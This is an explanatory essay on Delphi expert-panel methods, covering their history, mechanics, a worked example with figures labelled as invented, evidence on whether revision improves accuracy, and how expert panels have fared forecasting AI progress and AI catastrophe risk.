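# Delphi studies and AI-assisted Delphi methods for forecasting artificial intelligence

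## What is a Delphi study, and how does it work?

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions in two or more rounds. Before each new round, the panelists see a summary of the panel's answers, and they can then revise their own. Dalkey, in *Delphi*, described the method as a set of procedures for "eliciting and refining the opinions of a group of people", whereas an ordinary poll only elicits them.

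Researchers use the Delphi method when they have too little data for a statistical forecast, as is the case for many questions about artificial intelligence. For example, there are no earlier cases from which to estimate when machines will do most paid work or how likely an AI catastrophe is, so any estimate has to rely on people's judgment.

Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, found 19,831 English-language journal articles on Delphi up to May 2022, 65% of which were in medical journals. Medical panels often use the method to decide questions such as which outcomes every trial of a treatment should measure. Technology forecasting is the older use. Japan's science-policy institute, NISTEP, has run national Delphi surveys on technology since 1971 and completed its ninth in 2009. Daye (2018) describes how recognised experts in these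 surveys estimate when particular innovations will arrive and when Japanese society will adopt them. Forecasting is the harder use, because a panel that fully agrees on a date can still be wrong.

### The first experiment at RAND

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. In 1948 RAND conceived a "Prediction Study", later called Project Delphi, to give the Air Force better forecasts of how technology would change warfare. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, the project team wanted a reliable expert consensus to use in place of evidence where none existed. The inventors were never happy with the name, which alludes to the Greek oracle.

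Norman Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer applied the idea in a study that RAND completed in 1951 and that stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the study in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Their stated aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts" by using a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between.

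According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the two men asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360 (the article's opening paragraph gives the upper figure as 367). The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to a little over twice the lowest.

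The estimates converged dramatically, but nobody knew the right number, so nobody could tell whether the panel had moved towards it. Answers also converged in later trials at RAND. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases a wide spread in the first round shrank steadily in later rounds.

RAND also published one of the harshest early criticisms of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged Delphi by the standards of social experiments and test design, and concluded that the conventional form was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, "and probably in practice". He thought it should be kept, at most, as an informal way of generating ideas. His criticism still applies to any study that reports only how closely its experts agreed.

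### From choosing the panel to the final answer

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) set out rules for running a Delphi and warned that planned experiments might overturn some of them. They recommend between five and 20 panelists from different specialities, whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. A panel forecasting AI might include chip engineers and labour economists as well as people who train models. Bigger panels bring more perspectives but cost more to run. The two direct experiments on panel size that Rowe and Wright cite found no clear difference in accuracy, but they tested panels of only three to 11 members, so they provide no direct evidence about panels of hundreds.

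The researchers then write the questions. A forecasting question should be worded so that a stranger could later judge the answer true or false. "When will robots be able to do housework?" is too vague, because two people could watch the same robot in 2035 and disagree about whether it can do housework. A usable version specifies the task, the conditions and who will judge the result. Rowe and Wright also recommend balanced wording, with short definitions and no emotive terms, and prefer frequencies ("in how many cases out of 100?") to probabilities.

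In the first round of a classical Delphi study, panelists list the issues they consider important instead of answering fixed questions. The facilitator, the person or program that summarises each round for the next, then builds a questionnaire from these lists. Most studies skip this step and start with prepared questions, which is simpler for everyone but limits the panel to issues the researchers had already thought of.

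Once the questions are fixed, each panelist gives an estimate and, in a well-run study, a written reason for it, called a rationale. The facilitator collects these and reports back the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and the interquartile range (the span containing the middle half of the answers). Olaf Helmer (cited as Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) treated this range as crucial in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. In his procedure, the facilitator invites anyone whose answer falls outside the range to defend or reconsider it. Rowe and Wright favor collecting reasons from everyone, since two people who name the same year may have different reasons for it. The panel then answers again.

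Most of these rules address problems that arise in committees. In a meeting, people defer to the most senior or most stubborn person and hesitate to contradict a majority. Anonymity is meant to prevent this by having panelists weigh arguments without knowing who made them. Repetition lets panelists change their answers, and they lose no face by doing so because nobody else knows what they first answered. Controlled feedback is meant to keep the most vocal members from setting the agenda, since the summary includes every panelist's estimate.

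Delphi only partly protects panelists from group pressure. A panelist who is told only that the median is 2032 learns where the majority stands but not why. Rowe and Wright suspect that sharing statistics alone encourages group pressure, which is a large part of their case for circulating reasons. Facilitators also have influence. If they condense 40 rationales into one page and leave out the best argument, the panel never sees it.

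Researchers also have to decide when to stop. Some fix the number of rounds at the outset. Others use a consensus criterion, a rule for when answers count as agreement. Such a rule might require 75% of panelists to choose the same option, or an interquartile range no wider than five years. The medical study *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method* describes rounds continuing until the panel meets a criterion set in advance. Setting it in advance is important because a researcher who looks at the answers first can nearly always find a rule that those answers satisfy.

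Rowe and Wright prefer to stop when the answers are stable, and think three structured rounds are generally enough. Stable answers may still be far apart, but if panelists have solid grounds for differing, Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to run more rounds to force agreement. Some panelists also drop out with each extra round, and their departure can be mistaken for convergence.

The last step is to combine the final answers into one. Researchers usually weight every panelist equally and take the mean or the median. The choice between the two can matter more than the panelists' revisions.

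### A worked example

Suppose seven experts are asked in which calendar year a robot on general sale will first clear the table, wash up and put away the dishes in ten homes that are new to it. The robot must do this without human help and in front of independent judges. All the figures here are invented.

| Panelist | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2030 |
| B | 2029 | 2030 |
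| C | 2030 | 2031 |
| D | 2032 | 2033 |
| E | 2035 | 2035 |
| F | 2040 | 2038 |
| G | 2065 | 2055 |
| Median | 2032 | 2033 |
| Interquartile range | 2029–2040 | 2030–2038 |
| Mean | 2037 | 2036 |

In the first round, the median is 2032, the fourth of the seven answers in order. The lower quartile is 2029, the middle of the three lowest answers, and the upper quartile is 2040, the middle of the three highest, so the interquartile range is 11 years. Counted in years from 2000, the answers sum to 28 + 29 + 30 + 32 + 35 + 40 + 65 = 259. Dividing by 7 gives 37, so the mean is 2037, five years later than the median.

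The facilitator sends the panel the median and the range and asks A and G, whose estimates lie outside the range, to explain their reasoning. A writes that laboratory robots can already do most of the task. G replies that the question requires a product on general sale, and that no manufacturer will accept liability for a machine that handles knives and hot water near children. Several panelists had overlooked the words "on general sale" and move their estimates a little later. G concedes that the laboratory results are better than expected and makes the estimate ten years earlier.

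In the second round the years sum to 30 + 30 + 31 + 33 + 35 + 38 + 55 = 252, and the mean is 2036. The interquartile range has narrowed from 11 years to eight, but the median has moved a year later and the mean a year earlier. A newspaper could therefore use the median to report that experts now expect the robot later than before, or the mean to report that they expect it sooner, and the arithmetic would be correct in either case.

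Panelist G accounts for most of the gap. Without G, the second-round mean would be just under 2033, so one of the seven panelists adds about three years. If G had answered 2155, the mean would rise to 2050 and the median would stay at 2033. If G had answered "never", as people do when the subject is AI, the mean would be undefined, but the median is defined as long as fewer than half the panel answer "never". Rowe and Wright mention the median and the trimmed mean as remedies for extreme values. A trimmed mean leaves out answers at both ends. Without the highest and lowest answers here, the other five average 2033.4.

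The gap between the median and the mean can be much wider when experts estimate the probability of a rare disaster. If five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.8%. Which is better depends on whether the fifth expert has seen something the others missed or has misread the question. We can't tell from the numbers alone, but we might be able to from the experts' rationales.

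In the invented study, whether the panel reaches consensus also depends on the stopping rule. If consensus means an interquartile range of ten years or less, the panel reaches it after the second round, but if it means five years or less, the panel does not. A researcher looking for stability would probably want a third round, since G has just moved by a decade. If G had instead dropped out after the first round, the interquartile range of the remaining six first-round answers would have been 2029 to 2035, narrowing from 11 years to six without anyone changing their mind.

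### Variants

Delphi rounds conducted by post are slow. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that within a few years each expert could have a console linked to a computer, which would work out the group's response and return it. A real-time Delphi works roughly this way over the internet, without separate rounds. Panelists log in whenever they like, see the current median, range and reasons as soon as they have answered, and may revise their answers until the study closes. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described a version in 2006, after the US defence research agency DARPA had paid for work on a faster procedure. The facilitator has less to do between answers, and the study takes less time. However, panelists no longer all respond to the same summary, because someone who answers on the first day may see the views of three colleagues, while a latecomer may see those of 50.

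In a policy Delphi, the organisers want to bring out opposing views and the reasons for them, so they don't need a consensus criterion. They often ask how desirable and feasible a measure is, as well as how probable, and collect arguments on both sides. If half the panel wants to license the largest AI models and half thinks licensing would entrench the largest companies, the organisers would report the split, because a median between the two positions would describe nobody's opinion.

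The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) restores discussion among the experts. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees the estimates and discusses them, partly to check that everyone has read the question the same way. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The older Nominal Group Technique works in much the same way. In the robot example, a short discussion would have cleared up what "on general sale" meant. But discussion also removes some of the protection of anonymity. Rowe and Wright note that it may give extra influence to the most vocal or eloquent panelists, even if everyone votes alone afterwards.

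### Surveys, prediction markets and Cooke's classical model

In a one-off survey, each person answers once without seeing anyone else's answers. This keeps the answers independent, and such surveys are cheap enough to reach thousands of people. But respondents who have misread a question or missed a relevant fact have no opportunity to find out. Many well-known forecasts about AI come from one-off surveys, which newspapers sometimes fail to distinguish from Delphi studies.

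A prediction market combines opinions through trade. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, and observers read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. Traders have money at stake and can react to news within minutes. They don't have to explain their trades, so a market produces a probability without the rationales. Markets work poorly for distant questions, since a contract about 2050 ties up money for more than two decades.

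Other methods differ from Delphi in how much weight they give each expert. An early RAND paper, *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964), tried unequal weights, computing a consensus from panelists' ratings of their own competence. Self-ratings may give confident experts too much weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, whose true answers the organisers know or soon will know.

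For each test question, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it; a middle value, with an equal chance that the truth lies above or below it; and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. If the expert's ranges are right, then over 20 questions, on average, one true value should fall below the low number, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high number. If five fall in each of these four intervals instead, the expert's ranges are far too narrow, because half the true values lie outside them.

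The model measures that failure as the probability that an expert with correct ranges would do at least this badly by chance. The test statistic is 2N times the sum of s × ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, and s and p are the observed and expected shares in each of the four intervals. Here it is 40 × 0.511, or about 20.4. Under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.00014, or about one in 7,000. The model multiplies this accuracy score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts get little credit for playing safe with very wide ranges. An expert whose accuracy score falls below a threshold gets no weight.

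In Cooke's model, experts do not normally see one another's answers, so the model improves a forecast by choosing among experts, whereas Delphi tries to improve the experts' answers. Suitable test questions for Cooke's model are hard to find. For AI, researchers can ask about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales, but they need a further argument to show that experts who predict these well will also do well on a question about 2045.

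### Measuring whether a forecast was good

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a panel gives each of 50 events a 20% chance and 15 of them happen, the observed frequency is 30%, so the panel's probabilities were ten percentage points too low. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be almost perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

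The Brier score is stricter, because it also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For each yes-or-no question, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to something that happens, and 30% and 60% to two things that do not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.16. Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so Brier scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same version.)

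When the answer is a quantity, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimates and true values. Studies of probabilities and percentages report it in percentage points; for the dishwashing robot, it is in years. If the robot passes its test in 2031, the seven first-round answers missed by 3, 2, 1, 1, 4, 9 and 34 years, an average of 7.7. The second-round answers missed by 1, 1, 0, 2, 4, 7 and 24 years, an average of 5.6. The average error therefore fell by about two years, but G accounted for ten of the 15 years by which the total error shrank. The panel's mean also improved, from six years off to five, but its median, which most studies would publish as the forecast, worsened from one year off to two.

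## Does revising after feedback make forecasts more accurate?

In the robot example, revision brought most panelists closer to the true date but moved the median further from it. Real panels can do the same, so researchers need to check final forecasts against the answers to find out whether revision helps. RAND researchers did this in the 1960s by asking students questions with known answers, and most later experimenters did the same. In most of these experiments the group's answer became more accurate, though often not by much.

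### Holdouts and swingers

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) divides panelists into "holdouts", who keep their first answer after seeing the feedback, and "swingers", who change it. The argument for revision is that if the holdouts know more and the swingers move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the holdouts' answers and therefore towards the truth.

Suppose ten experts forecast the year of some event. Four know the subject well and give an average answer of 2034, while the other six average 2044, so the panel's mean is 2040. After seeing this mean, the four keep their answers and the six each move halfway to 2040, which brings their average to 2042. The new panel mean is (4 × 2034 + 6 × 2042) / 10 = 2038.8.

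A few knowledgeable people can't pull the average very far just by refusing to move. If holdouts make up a share p of the panel, and the swingers close a fraction a of the gap between their answers and the mean, the mean moves a × p of the way to the holdouts' average. Here that is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of six years, or 1.2 years. Even if all six swingers had moved the whole way to the mean of 2040, the new mean would only have fallen to 2037.6.

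By the same arithmetic, revising makes the forecast less accurate if the wrong people keep their original estimates. If the event happens in 2044, the revisions above made the forecast worse. If the four who know the subject instead move halfway to 2040 while the other six don't move, the mean rises to 2041.2.

Rowe and Wright point out that if the least confident panelists change their forecasts most, revision improves accuracy only when the more confident panelists also know more. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found in 1975 that confident panelists did change less. Rowe and Wright found no such link in their own 1996 experiment, but they did find that panelists who were more accurate in the first round changed less, and that the group's average moved towards them. This directly supports the theory that more knowledgeable panelists change their forecasts less, though it comes from a single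 experiment.

The theory also assumes that some panelists know more than others. In Rowe and Wright's example, a group guessing the diameter of Jupiter may converge on an average of uninformed guesses without becoming more accurate. Jolson and Rossow tested a similar idea in 1971 with separate panels of computer-company staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on other questions.

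Calling people experts doesn't guarantee that they have this extra knowledge. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) collected comparisons of expert and lay panels and found little difference in most of them. In one, 26 specialists and 25 housewives forecast the future of communications services in the home, and their answers were remarkably similar. The two panels must therefore have been about equally accurate, whatever happened later, so the specialists' training added very little on those questions. This matters for AI, where someone may know a great deal about training models but not much about how quickly hospitals buy software.

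Moving toward the majority view doesn't by itself change a group's median, which shifts only when someone's revised answer crosses it. Dalkey nevertheless found that medians improved more often than they worsened. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the true answer tended to change their answers more. He called this effect the pull of the truth and found it much weaker than the pull of the median. He could only suggest that people still had relevant information they hadn't used in the first round.

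### What averaging can and cannot remove

Revision helps only if the revised forecast is more accurate than the average of the first-round answers. That average is often good already because individual errors partly cancel, though they cancel less when the errors are similar.

Suppose there are n experts with no bias, each expert's error has variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

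[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the experts' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance of the error from s² to a tenth of s². But experts read the same papers and hear the same rumours, so some correlation is likely. With r = 0.3, ten experts reduce the variance to s²(0.3 + 0.07) = 0.37s², and adding 40 more only reduces it to s²(0.3 + 0.014) = 0.314s². At that correlation, no panel can get below 0.3s², which is what three or four independent experts would achieve.

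A shared bias is worse because averaging doesn't reduce it. If each expert's answer is too early by b years on average, so is the mean, and its expected squared error is b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n). With b = 5 years, s = 10 years and r = 0.3, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 7.9 years for ten experts and 7.5 for 50, and it never falls below 7.4. Even if the errors were independent, a very large panel would still be off by about five years. The median has the same problem, since moving every answer five years earlier moves the median by the same amount.

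Dalkey's students showed signs of bias even on factual questions. The average error of their medians was clearly larger than sampling error alone would produce in groups of 14.

Feedback can reduce disagreement and make each expert more accurate on average without improving the panel's mean forecast. Suppose ten experts have no shared bias, and their errors each have variance s² and a pairwise correlation of 0.3. If they all move halfway to the panel's mean, the spread of their answers halves, and each expert's expected squared error falls from s² to about 0.53s². The correlation between their errors rises to about 0.67. The mean doesn't move, so its variance stays at 0.37s².

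The group's forecast improves only if the less accurate panelists revise their estimates more than the accurate ones do, or if someone introduces a fact or argument that corrects an error the panelists share.

### What the experiments found

Dalkey ran his experiments at RAND in 1968, mostly with upper-level and graduate students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions asked for the kind of facts found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The subjects didn't know the answers but could make an informed guess. Between rounds they saw the group's median and quartiles.

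From the first round to the second, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the medians that changed improved. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse. However, when the first median was already very close to the truth, changes tended to make it less accurate.

Between the first and second rounds, the spread of answers shrank much more than their error did. A narrow spread was a reasonable sign of a small error in the first round, but a less reliable one in the second. Dalkey thought "too much convergence" had occurred. A five-year range in a second round is therefore less trustworthy than the same range in a first round, although published Delphi studies often present the narrower range as an achievement.

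Thirty years later, Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments that compared Delphi with a plain average, taken either from separate individuals or from the panel's own first round. They counted 12 studies in favour of Delphi, two against and two ties. Their 2001 chapter shows how varied the 12 were:

| Delphi compared with a plain average | Studies |
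|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 5 |
| More accurate more often than not, or not significantly so | 5 |
| More accurate only under some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

Two of the five significant results may come from the same data. The count also weights every study equally, regardless of sample size or effect size, so it is of little use for estimating how large an improvement to expect. Rowe and Wright warn that the gain is not always big enough to justify the time and expense.

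Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that panels' forecasts of when an event would happen became more accurate over successive rounds, but their forecasts of whether it would happen did not. On this evidence, a panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe this century has less to gain from revision than one forecasting the year in which robots will do housework.

In two studies, Delphi groups usually became less accurate after revising their answers. In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, the groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight questions. Boje and Murnighan's 1982 panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four questions.

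Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi did better than ordinary face-to-face groups, one in which it did worse, and two ties. In a further study, by Brockhoff in 1975, Delphi did better on almanac questions but worse on forecasting questions, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. That result casts some doubt on applying findings from almanac questions to forecasting. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods.

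Delphi's results in these comparisons depend a lot on how the experimenters run the meetings it is compared with. In the 1960s Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, and the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the other groups on two. Sackman called the comparison a straw man because the other groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each index, whether or not they had finished. He also complained that Campbell hadn't checked either method against simply extending the existing trend, which is a fair complaint about forecasts one quarter ahead. In research that OBrien describes, eight sets of expert forecasts of US national output missed by $10 billion on average, and repeating the previous year's increase missed by $12 billion.

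Some of Delphi's benefit may come before anyone revises their forecast. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (Sniezek, 1989), existing work groups made real sales forecasts using four methods. All four methods beat the average of the members' earlier individual forecasts, and one of the two largest improvements came in the first round of the Delphi, before any feedback. Rowe and Wright suggest that people may think harder when they know others will see their answers. If so, comparing the first and final rounds understates Delphi's benefit, because it leaves out the accuracy people gain from expecting feedback before they receive any.

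### Numbers, rationales and discussion

Some experiments have included control groups that answer the same questions again without seeing anyone else's answers. In two such comparisons, by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues, feedback either made no difference to accuracy or reduced it, compared with answering again without feedback.

Most experiments supplied only a mean or median as feedback. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, some panelists answered again without feedback, some saw the group's averages, and some saw other panelists' reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, while the other groups' changes on the whole were not.

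This is only one experiment, but I think it is the strongest evidence for collecting rationales, because it separates the effect of an argument from the effect of a majority. In 1974, Best found that giving people reasons and averages together could produce more accurate judgments than giving them averages alone. Dalkey found no benefit from adding reasons, but he collected them only from people whose answers lay outside the middle half, and the experimenters summarised them before passing them on. Almanac questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa, may also give people little to argue about. A panel forecasting AI has more to discuss, such as whether the supply of chips will limit progress, so rationales could help it more, but we can't establish that from the almanac experiments.

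If written reasons help, live discussion might help more, but it may also make everyone's errors more alike, which raises r in the formula above. Researchers have tested the IDEA protocol, in which participants make private estimates before and after a discussion, on real forecasts of geopolitical events. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that it performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also used geopolitical forecasts, found that the loss of independence was fairly modest and that greater group accuracy made up for it.

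These results are closer to AI forecasting than the almanac experiments, because participants were predicting events rather than recalling facts. But they don't show that discussion is clearly better. In older comparisons of Delphi with the Nominal Group Technique, which includes discussion, two studies favoured discussion, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changing one's mind after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinions are protected.

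### Persuasion or conformity?

Sackman argued in a RAND report, also published as the book *Delphi Critique* (1975), that Delphi panels converge mostly because the facilitator tells them the "correct" answer. Panelists know that the final report will present the median as the best estimate, so seeing the median gives them something to conform to. Anyone who still disagrees after three rounds may give in to spare the panel another questionnaire. The holdout theory fails if the panelists who give in are the ones who know most.

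He compared this with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. Sherif put people in a completely dark room with one point of light, which seemed to drift although it was fixed. When people judged by themselves how far it moved, they gave very different distances. When they judged in groups of two or three and could hear each other's answers, they converged on a group norm within a few sessions.

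Sherif's experiment shows that people can reach agreement without any information, but not that Delphi panels are in that position. Sherif's participants had no information about the light's movement, whereas Dalkey's students knew something about telephones and marines, and the students' medians improved more often than not. An AI panel is probably somewhere in between. Its members have real evidence about next year's models and very little about 2060, so I would worry more about Sherif's effect in longer-range forecasts.

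Sackman also doubted that panelists put enough thought into their answers for revision to improve them. He timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire for Bell Canada and finished in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds per item. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in the answers.

According to OBrien, Olaf Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to replies in 1975. Twiss, another critic of the report, said Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. But Helmer admitted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed much more research. After reviewing the evidence, OBrien thought Delphi's validity was still unestablished after 25 years.

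Woudenberg came close to Sackman's view in a 1991 review, *An evaluation of Delphi*. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and thought that panels reached consensus mainly because they felt pressure to conform to the statistics fed back to them. Rowe and Wright's favourable count came eight years later, but 15 of the 16 studies in their comparison with plain averages had appeared by 1990. Newer data therefore can't explain much of the disagreement, which is largely about how to read a small set of mixed results and whether "better than a plain average" is enough.

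Rowe and Wright's main answer to critics is that the experiments tested a poor imitation of Delphi. The participants were students rather than experts, they answered trivia questions instead of making forecasts, and their feedback consisted of averages without reasons. I think Rowe and Wright are right about the experiments, but if these studies are too unlike a real Delphi for the failures to matter, the 12 successes are weak evidence for the method too.

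Researchers have been slow to produce better tests of the Delphi method. *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) cites an estimate that researchers had carried out about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979, but still lists incomplete evaluation among the main criticisms of the method.

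## How accurate have expert panels been about AI?

Expert panels have predicted AI progress both far too early and far too late. In 1964 a RAND panel expected a machine to outscore nearly everyone on an IQ test by 1990, which was more than 30 years too early. Since 2022 panels have mostly made the opposite mistake, and AI systems have passed tests years before the experts expected. Many other forecasts can't be scored because the question writers never defined what would count as success.

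### The RAND automation panel of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains some of the earliest Delphi forecasts about machine intelligence. Its six panels, including one on automation, looked as far as 50 years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 panelists answered each one. For each event, panelists gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having happened.

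| Milestone | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Roughly right for airliners over the United States, but not for all aircraft |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | – | Did not happen; US clerical employment grew in the 1970s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | – | Canadian weather bulletins in 1977; everyday text only from about 2016 |
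| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Depends on what counts as a decision |
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before 2023 |
| International agreements guarantee everyone a minimum income out of automation's output | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Did not happen |

Two of the medians are ranges because Gordon and Helmer listed the events in order of date, and these two come between an event dated 1974 and another dated 1979.

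The IQ forecast bears most directly on AI, and Gordon and Helmer changed its wording during the study. They first asked the panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2025. In the last questionnaire, they explained that "comprehends" only meant that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range of the middle half shrank from 40 years to 16.

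Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of better wording producing better agreement, and by the end the panelists were probably closer to answering the same question. But no machine could do anything of the kind in 1990. In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and calculated a verbal IQ of 155. ChatGPT couldn't take the parts that use pictures and blocks, and its training text may have included similar questions, so 2023 is the earliest defensible date. The range from the third questionnaire included 2023, but the last round narrowed it to a range that ended 23 years earlier.

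The panel's final range for the IQ test was narrow even by the standards of the study. Gordon and Helmer noticed that answers were more spread out for more distant events. If the median was x years ahead, the quartiles were on average about 2x/3 and 5x/3 years ahead. For an event 26 years away, this puts the quartiles at 17 and 43 years, or 1981 and 2007. The panel's range was ten years narrower. Across the repeated questions, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. The automation panel converged less than the other three panels that Gordon and Helmer compared, and its ranges typically shrank by only about a quarter.

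RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) judges the study more favorably. It reports that many of the predictions came true, including automatic translators and jobs lost to robots. Both exist, but good general translation arrived about 40 years after the panel's date, so the 1964 forecast would have misled anyone who used it to plan a translation department. If timing is ignored, a forecast of any plausible invention can fail only if nobody ever builds it.

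### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record of checking its own Delphi forecasts. Its national surveys cover hundreds of technologies over the next 30 years or so. They are full Delphi studies, with two rounds and feedback in between. About 20 years after each survey, assessors decide whether each technology has been realised, partly realised or not realised.

According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true. That figure includes the topics that were only partly realised, and the breakdown is much less flattering:

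| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

On average across the five surveys, fewer than one topic in five was fully realised, and more than half were partly realised. The fully realised share fell with every survey. Perhaps later panels were more optimistic, the organisers chose harder topics, or the assessors became stricter. We can't distinguish these explanations from the percentages alone.

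"Partly realised" is a broad category. If the topic is a household robot that cooks and cleans, a robot vacuum cleaner might count as partial success, although most people would disagree. The assessors also judge whether a technology exists at the time of assessment, not whether it arrived in the forecast year, so a panel that forecast 1985 for something that appeared in 1993 could still get full credit in 1994.

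Assessors have since tried to base these judgments on more evidence. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reassessed topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, all from the 1990s. The assessors made a first judgment of each topic, searched public sources for evidence on those that seemed to have come true, and sent experts a questionnaire about topics they couldn't settle objectively. The final grades were then decided at a meeting. This is more careful than a quick vote, but experts are still grading other experts' predictions, and the grades for disputed topics depend most on opinion.

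The second round seems to make Japanese panels a little more cautious. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions moved the expected date two or three years later for about 20% of topics and narrowed the spread of answers by five years for about half. Later dates are an improvement if the panels start out too optimistic, but a shift of two or three years is small compared with an error of decades. The overall success rates are also a weak guide to the accuracy of AI forecasts, because they cover every field from medicine to space.

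### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a much more elaborate exercise between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity's survival from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on past forecasting questions, and 80 were experts, mostly in these risks.

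In the first stage, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, compared reasons and revised their forecasts. In the third, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and arguments, and everyone made a final forecast. The organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

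The AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged, even after months of debate and millions of written words. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The tournament's largest disagreement was about AI.

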